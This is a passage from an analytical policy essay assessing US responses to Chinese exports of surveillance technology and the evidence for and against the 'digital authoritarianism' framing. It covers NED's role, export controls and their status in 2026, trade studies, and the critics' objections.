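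Shanthi Kalathil's appointment is better evidence of a connection. She was senior director of the Forum before joining the Biden administration, according to the Wilson Center's *Shanthi Kalathil*. She had also written about sharp power with Walker and Ludwig. In an extract in Democracy Digest's *Advancing or retarding democracy?*, the three argued that analysts should try to measure it, though they expected precise measurement to be hard.

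Kalathil, a former head of the Forum, became coordinator for democracy and human rights at the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) after the administration began in January 2021. The USC Center on Communication Leadership & Policy describes her as the council's top official coordinating policy on democratic renewal and human rights. She oversaw the organisation of the December 2021 Summit, where the initiative began.

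This makes it likely that people planning the Summit knew the Forum's ideas well, but it does not show that Kalathil proposed the export control initiative or wrote any of it. Planning memos or drafts, or an account by an official who took part, could settle the question.

The case for crediting NED with the listings is much weaker. Commerce acted in 2019 over Xinjiang, a year and a half before NED published Hoffman's report on sharp power and technology, and it already had the legal tools. The 2019 and 2023 rules cite statutes and committee findings, and the 2023 rule also cites the Esquel case. Neither mentions NED or sharp power. That omission proves little by itself, because regulations seldom credit think tanks, but the stated grounds are enough to explain the decisions.

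Commercial spyware was another independent reason for action. At the 2023 Summit, 11 countries issued a joint statement on countering its misuse, and more had joined by September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Countries Commit to Enforce Spyware Tech Export Controls* (2024). The problem involved companies from friendly countries, so the case for action didn't need a theory of Chinese and Russian influence and gained little from one. Military competition with China likewise explains export-control listings that would make sense even if China sold no surveillance cameras abroad.

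The broader idea of digital authoritarianism probably did more to shape how officials explained their policy. Rozman Kendler told the initiative's plenary meeting in September 2023 that modern technology had "supercharged the ability of authoritarian regimes to exercise social control". NED had helped spread this idea, but so had Freedom House and Brookings.

### Where the policies stand in 2026

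Under the second Trump administration, the human rights listings have largely remained in force, but the international effort has lost American support. Miller & Chevalier report 143 additions to the Entity List and one removal in 2025, and no changes in the first half of 2026. So at most one of the earlier human rights listings had been removed by mid-2026.

The administration has been less willing to extend the controls when they might disturb relations with Beijing. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule, which would apply the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Without the rule, a supplier can often sell to a listed camera maker's unlisted subsidiary with no licence, even though a sale to the parent would require one. The Bureau suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China.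 Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* notes that Commerce also withdrew a proposal to revise which items, such as police restraints and stun guns, it controls for crime-control reasons. The proposal would have removed some items and added others, so its withdrawal was not simply a retreat on human rights.

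Alleged abuses in Xinjiang still lead the United States to restrict trade. On July 31, 2026, the administration barred imports from 43 more companies, in industries such as cotton, metals, food and lithium, over alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities. This was the largest single addition since the forced labour law behind the ban passed in 2021. *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026) puts the total at 187. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List, which is separate from Commerce's similarly named list, keeps goods out of the United States but does not restrict what Chinese companies receive.

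Cooperation with other governments has fared worse. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave a long list of international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition. The coalition received formal notice on February 10 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the organisations had become "dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests", as quoted in TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*.

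The Summit series seems to have lapsed without a formal ending. NED took part in the 2024 Seoul meeting through roundtables and panels, but the administration that took office in January 2025 ended most American funding for democracy abroad. Youngs and Carothers (2026), in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support*, found no obvious successor to the United States as the leading convener of democracies. Brazil, Chile and Spain did not invite the United States to a meeting on democracy they organised at the United Nations in 2025, according to Reuters' *US excluded from democracy meeting hosted by Brazil, Chile, Spain at UN*.

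There is little public evidence of activity under the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative since 2024. Its code of conduct is voluntary, so the United States can stop applying it without formally withdrawing, and the other subscribing states can continue to apply it without the United States.

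## Does the evidence support the framing, or is it a narrative of great-power rivalry?

People who warn of Chinese digital authoritarianism usually claim that Chinese surveillance tools have spread widely, that the tools strengthen repression where they are used, and that Beijing spreads them to export its model of government. The evidence is good on the spread of the tools, suggestive on repression and weak on Beijing's purpose. Critics who see only great-power rivalry in the idea therefore have their strongest case when they question Beijing's intentions.

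### How widely the tools have spread

The most thorough count of who sells facial-recognition technology to whom is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford. They started from the sources behind Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then searched company websites, news reports and a financial database listing 2,878 surveillance firms. Software picked out likely deals, and research assistants checked them.

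The study found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China came first with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. China's lead was clearer in the number of countries reached. Among the world's 100 largest economies, it sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

Some pairs of countries trade more in everything, so the economists also used trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics, as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a given country.

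The list of announced deals has gaps. The economists knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals and could not tell how many cameras each one covered. American firms may also keep quiet about selling to unpopular governments, although dropping the United States from the comparison hardly changed the results. These gaps cast little doubt on the basic claim that Chinese firms sell surveillance technology to most of the world's larger economies.

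### Whether the tools strengthen repression

China's surveillance AI deals are split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, which doesn't look like a trade among autocrats. A tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies appears only when these deals are compared with China's other advanced exports. On that measure, Beraja and colleagues found China 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such tilt.

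The timing of purchases is more informative. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies, in China's other advanced exports or in American surveillance AI. The measure of unrest is broad, since it counts investigations and expressions of disapproval in the news as well as protests. Still, this is fairly good evidence that some governments turn to Chinese suppliers when unrest rises at home.

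It is harder to establish whether the equipment then helps them. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had a larger decline in election quality. The economists do not treat the imports as the cause, and suggest that both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. This is plausible, because a ruler who is harassing the opposition is likely to want cameras as well.

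The same test on imports from the United States showed a decline of about the same size, though the estimate was much less certain. If that result holds, the buyer's politics matter more than the seller's nationality. Only one of 21 heavy importers during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, against five of 23 lighter importers, but this comparison rests on very few cases.

Valentin Weber relied on this research in his 2025 report for the Forum and wrote that "such impacts" would benefit Beijing by keeping friendly autocrats in power. The trade data support his account of the purchases but do not yet show the impacts.

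There is also reason to doubt how well the technology works. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. If the threshold is low, police sweep up harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Better software reduces these errors but does not remove the trade-off, because serious opponents are rare. If a city of a million people contained 100 protest organisers, and a system caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging one percent of everyone else, the police would receive about 10,100 names, only 90 of which would belong to organisers.

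The article describes China as swinging between crackdowns and sudden loosening, citing December 2022, when Beijing abandoned its strictest Covid controls after nationwide protests. The example fits loosely, since people were protesting against the lockdowns themselves and not only against errors in applying them. A ruler may also tolerate 10,000 mistaken interrogations if they frighten everyone else. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can chill speech and help a regime coerce more people, at least in the short run. They dispute the stronger claim that AI lets rulers stop opposition before it forms. Six months earlier, Weber (2025) had written in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that China was handing ever more surveillance tasks to AI. That may be true even if AI performs some of those tasks badly.

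Venezuela may test the framing. In the months before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, his government signed an agreement to adopt Chinese-built AI systems, according to ASPI's *Warning signals* (2026). Officials said they planned to add such systems to the country's existing surveillance. Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, led the initiative, and the United States has since installed her as acting president. ASPI found that she has not dismantled the surveillance apparatus. If the plan goes ahead, ASPI expects Venezuela to become one of the first countries outside China to use large language models for surveillance.

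ASPI's evidence is an agreement, official statements and laws that would accommodate the new tools. It reasonably supports a warning, but it cannot show an effect because the systems are not yet in place. The case is also hard to describe as a contest between two blocs, since a leader whom Washington put in office would be using the Chinese tools.

### Whether other governments can copy China

Some analysts doubt that China's methods can spread widely, whatever its companies sell, partly because of the cost. In their 2019 Brookings report, Polyakova and Meserole argued that Russia's approach might be easier to copy in the long run. It depends more on repressive laws and the intimidation of internet companies than on expensive filtering equipment, and far more countries resemble Russia than China in money and technical capacity.

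Weber replied that poor autocracies such as Zimbabwe and Uganda find the money anyway, because surveillance protects the regime. Chinese sellers also make buying easier with free trials, subsidised prices and state loans, and Ecuador paid for its system partly through a deal involving oil. This argument is persuasive about individual purchases but less secure as a general explanation, because Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid, including other official finance, were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Their result is also evidence against the rough calculation Samantha Hoffman gave Congress in 2019, which linked Chinese loans to smart-city deals.

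The two sides agree more than Weber's account suggests. Polyakova and Meserole doubted that most governments could afford all of the Chinese model, but they did not doubt that many would buy some of it. They also wrote that demand would probably grow as the equipment improved and became cheaper.

Minxin Pei, a political scientist and author of *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book on Chinese surveillance, raises a more serious difficulty. China's system relies on a disciplined ruling party, a large police force and a network of informers as well as machines. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei said that other autocracies cannot import the Chinese Communist Party or its informers, although they still gain from the hardware.

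Weber counters that China is far from the only state to have had a large security apparatus. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 if part-time spies and regular informers are included. A decade ago, China had about one uniformed officer for every 700 people. Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly a million members in 2022, in a population of 89 million. But these figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese figure covers uniformed police and excludes the informers, who are central to Pei's argument.

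Weber is more convincing on countries without such an apparatus, where Chinese companies supply training along with equipment. His main example is Zambia, which Freedom House rates as partly free and which had bought security equipment from Huawei. When local officials failed to get into the phones of political opponents, Huawei engineers helped them do it. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the episode in 2019. Weber adds that Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

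If the reporting is right, Zambia is one of the clearest cases of a Chinese company's staff taking part in political repression abroad. It also supports part of Pei's point, because the officials could not do the job until skilled people arrived to help. Huawei provided expertise for a particular operation, which is much less than a system of government. Weber concedes that such states need not match China's sophistication to suppress dissent. He and Pei can agree that imported tools help a government watch its opponents without making it a copy of China's government.

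### What Beijing wants

The best evidence that Beijing has aims beyond sales comes from Chinese official writing. *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (Carrozza 2025) examines Chinese-language texts on the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's overseas infrastructure programme. Those texts present it partly as a way to promote "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state should control the internet and data within its borders. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) also treats the Digital Silk Road as a platform for advancing China's model. Beijing evidently wants its ideas about the internet to spread, but that doesn't show that Chinese companies sell cameras for that reason.

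Weber lists four benefits to Beijing besides profit. Friendly regimes may last longer. Data that Chinese companies collect abroad becomes available to the party. Police in countries that hand over Chinese dissidents, as Thailand regularly does, can find those dissidents more easily. And other governments may adopt Chinese practices, as Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia did when they pursued gateways that would send all international internet traffic through a state-controlled point. These benefits are plausible but don't prove motive, and Beijing could value the first three without caring whether other countries copy its political system. Most of them are compatible with Weiss's view that the exports were mainly commercial.

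Chinese lending in Africa does not look much like a campaign either. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) found that Chinese state banks had lent more for technology projects there before the Digital Silk Road's launch than after it. It also found very little relationship between receiving loans and publicly backing Huawei at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms.

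Where Beijing does promote its rules, buyers often decline them. IANS's *Southeast Asian nations adopting China’s digital tech* (2026) summarises a later article by Carrozza, who found that governments in the region accept Chinese hardware but write their own rules. According to IANS, Indonesia's cyber agency bases its guidance on an international security standard, and Malaysia has endorsed UN norms for state behaviour online. This is good evidence that the region is not adopting a Chinese model wholesale. It is less reassuring about surveillance, because a country can follow international cybersecurity standards and still use its cameras to track protesters.

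### The objections to the framing

Many critics think Washington's account leaves out the governments that buy Chinese technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Don’t blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) argues that Western commentators overlook African governments' active part in acquiring the technology and so fail to hold them accountable. It calls for country-by-country evidence that Chinese tools serve repressive ends. The Diplomat's *What Critics Get Wrong About China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026), which draws on research in Ethiopia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, describes buyers who fully understand China's interests, have watched American platforms set the terms in their markets, and choose the dependency that seems cheaper and easier to manage.

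Kenya shows how such a choice can happen. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) traces the country's Huawei safe city system to the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall, which killed dozens of people and exposed failures in the security services. The government needed to be seen responding, and a Chinese state bank offered cheap credit. The rushed loan weakened competition and public scrutiny. Jili finds limited evidence, in Kenya or elsewhere, that these systems have meaningfully reduced crime or terrorism.

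This explanation of why the tools spread is convincing, and it fits the finding that unrest at home is associated with purchases. But the people under surveillance did not choose to buy the tools. Polyakova and Meserole report that Ethiopia's security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor opposition activists and journalists. A government can have rational reasons for preferring a supplier that imposes few conditions, and its critics may suffer as a result. Jili accepts that local demand does not excuse abuse.

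Another objection is that the framing overlooks suppliers and users in democracies. Feldstein's survey, as quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. These percentages do not measure how countries use the technology, but they make it hard to treat AI surveillance as distinctively authoritarian. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Israel sell surveillance tools and spyware to fragile democracies and illiberal governments.

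The Associated Press produced the most damaging evidence on this point. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reports an investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, confidential documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. It concluded that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's system over 25 years:

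- In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design the main policing system, known as the Golden Shield.
- Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, until sanctions intervened.
- Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, and to organisations supplying police with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022.

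IBM dismissed its past dealings as "old, stale interactions", and the companies that responded said they had followed the law. Weber told the AP that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability had been "close to zero".

So these technologies are not a purely Chinese invention that spread outwards. But Weber had already conceded in his Forum report that they are open to abuse wherever companies make them, and he focused on China because it lacks checks on power, a reason that holds whoever supplied the first equipment. The Entity List also restricted American suppliers, and Kang reports that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019.

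In *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, written for the think tank New America, Fang and Hwang (2023) worry about how techno-nationalism affects US domestic policy. They use the term for the belief that the United States and China are in a contest between rival technological models, in which national security outranks other interests. They argue that this belief makes a problem common to many countries look like a Chinese one. American politicians and journalists described China's social credit system as a score for every citizen, when it dealt mostly with businesses that broke regulations. American contractors such as Palantir and Clearview AI, whose products help police analyse data and recognise faces, attracted much less attention.

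Fang and Hwang's account of social credit is a useful warning about how exaggeration spreads, though not everyone who used the term "digital authoritarianism" exaggerated. In 2019, Polyakova and Meserole called a national score "more an aspiration than a reality." Fang and Hwang also say that Beijing uses digital tools for oppression, above all in Xinjiang. They want a common standard for Chinese and American companies, which the idea of digital authoritarianism does not rule out. The code of conduct from the second Summit for Democracy named no country, and Washington has blacklisted Israeli spyware firms. However, such measures deal with exports and do not cover an American police department that buys from an American company.

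*Biden's Campaign for "Digital Democracy" Is Really a Giveaway to Big Tech*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes further and argues that talk of defending democracy from China is a cover for opening foreign markets to American firms. It points out that the United States conducts mass surveillance around the world and presses poor countries to accept technology policies that benefit its companies. Some proposals fit this description, such as the Senate Democratic staff's plan for a consortium to build an American alternative to Chinese 5G. Export controls fit it badly, because they reduce American companies' sales. The AP investigation found that American companies made billions of dollars by supplying Chinese police and surveillance firms, so they often had a commercial interest in keeping the trade open.

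### An advocate with a stake

Another objection is that NED, a leading advocate of the framing, gets its money from the United States, one of the two rivals. That is a reason to check NED's claims, but it doesn't make them false. IBM also has an interest in playing down its work for Chinese police, and the authorities in Xinjiang have an interest in calling the United States "a true surveillance state", as they did in a statement to the AP. All of these claims can be checked against contracts, documents and what happened to people.

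Sources other than NED support some of the claims. University economists recorded the exports and their timing, and journalists reported the Zambian case. People connected with NED have also said or published things that do not fit a simple story of Chinese guilt, such as Weber's remark about American technology and the article on the limits of authoritarian AI in the *Journal of Democracy*, which NED helps to publish.

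NED's interest probably has more influence on which questions its researchers ask. A report on Chinese surveillance can be accurate in every statement and still leave the reader thinking that the problem is mainly Chinese, because nobody wrote a companion report on other suppliers. Correcting that impression requires comparing similar governments that bought from different countries. The American results in the economists' study provide an early and uncertain comparison of this kind.
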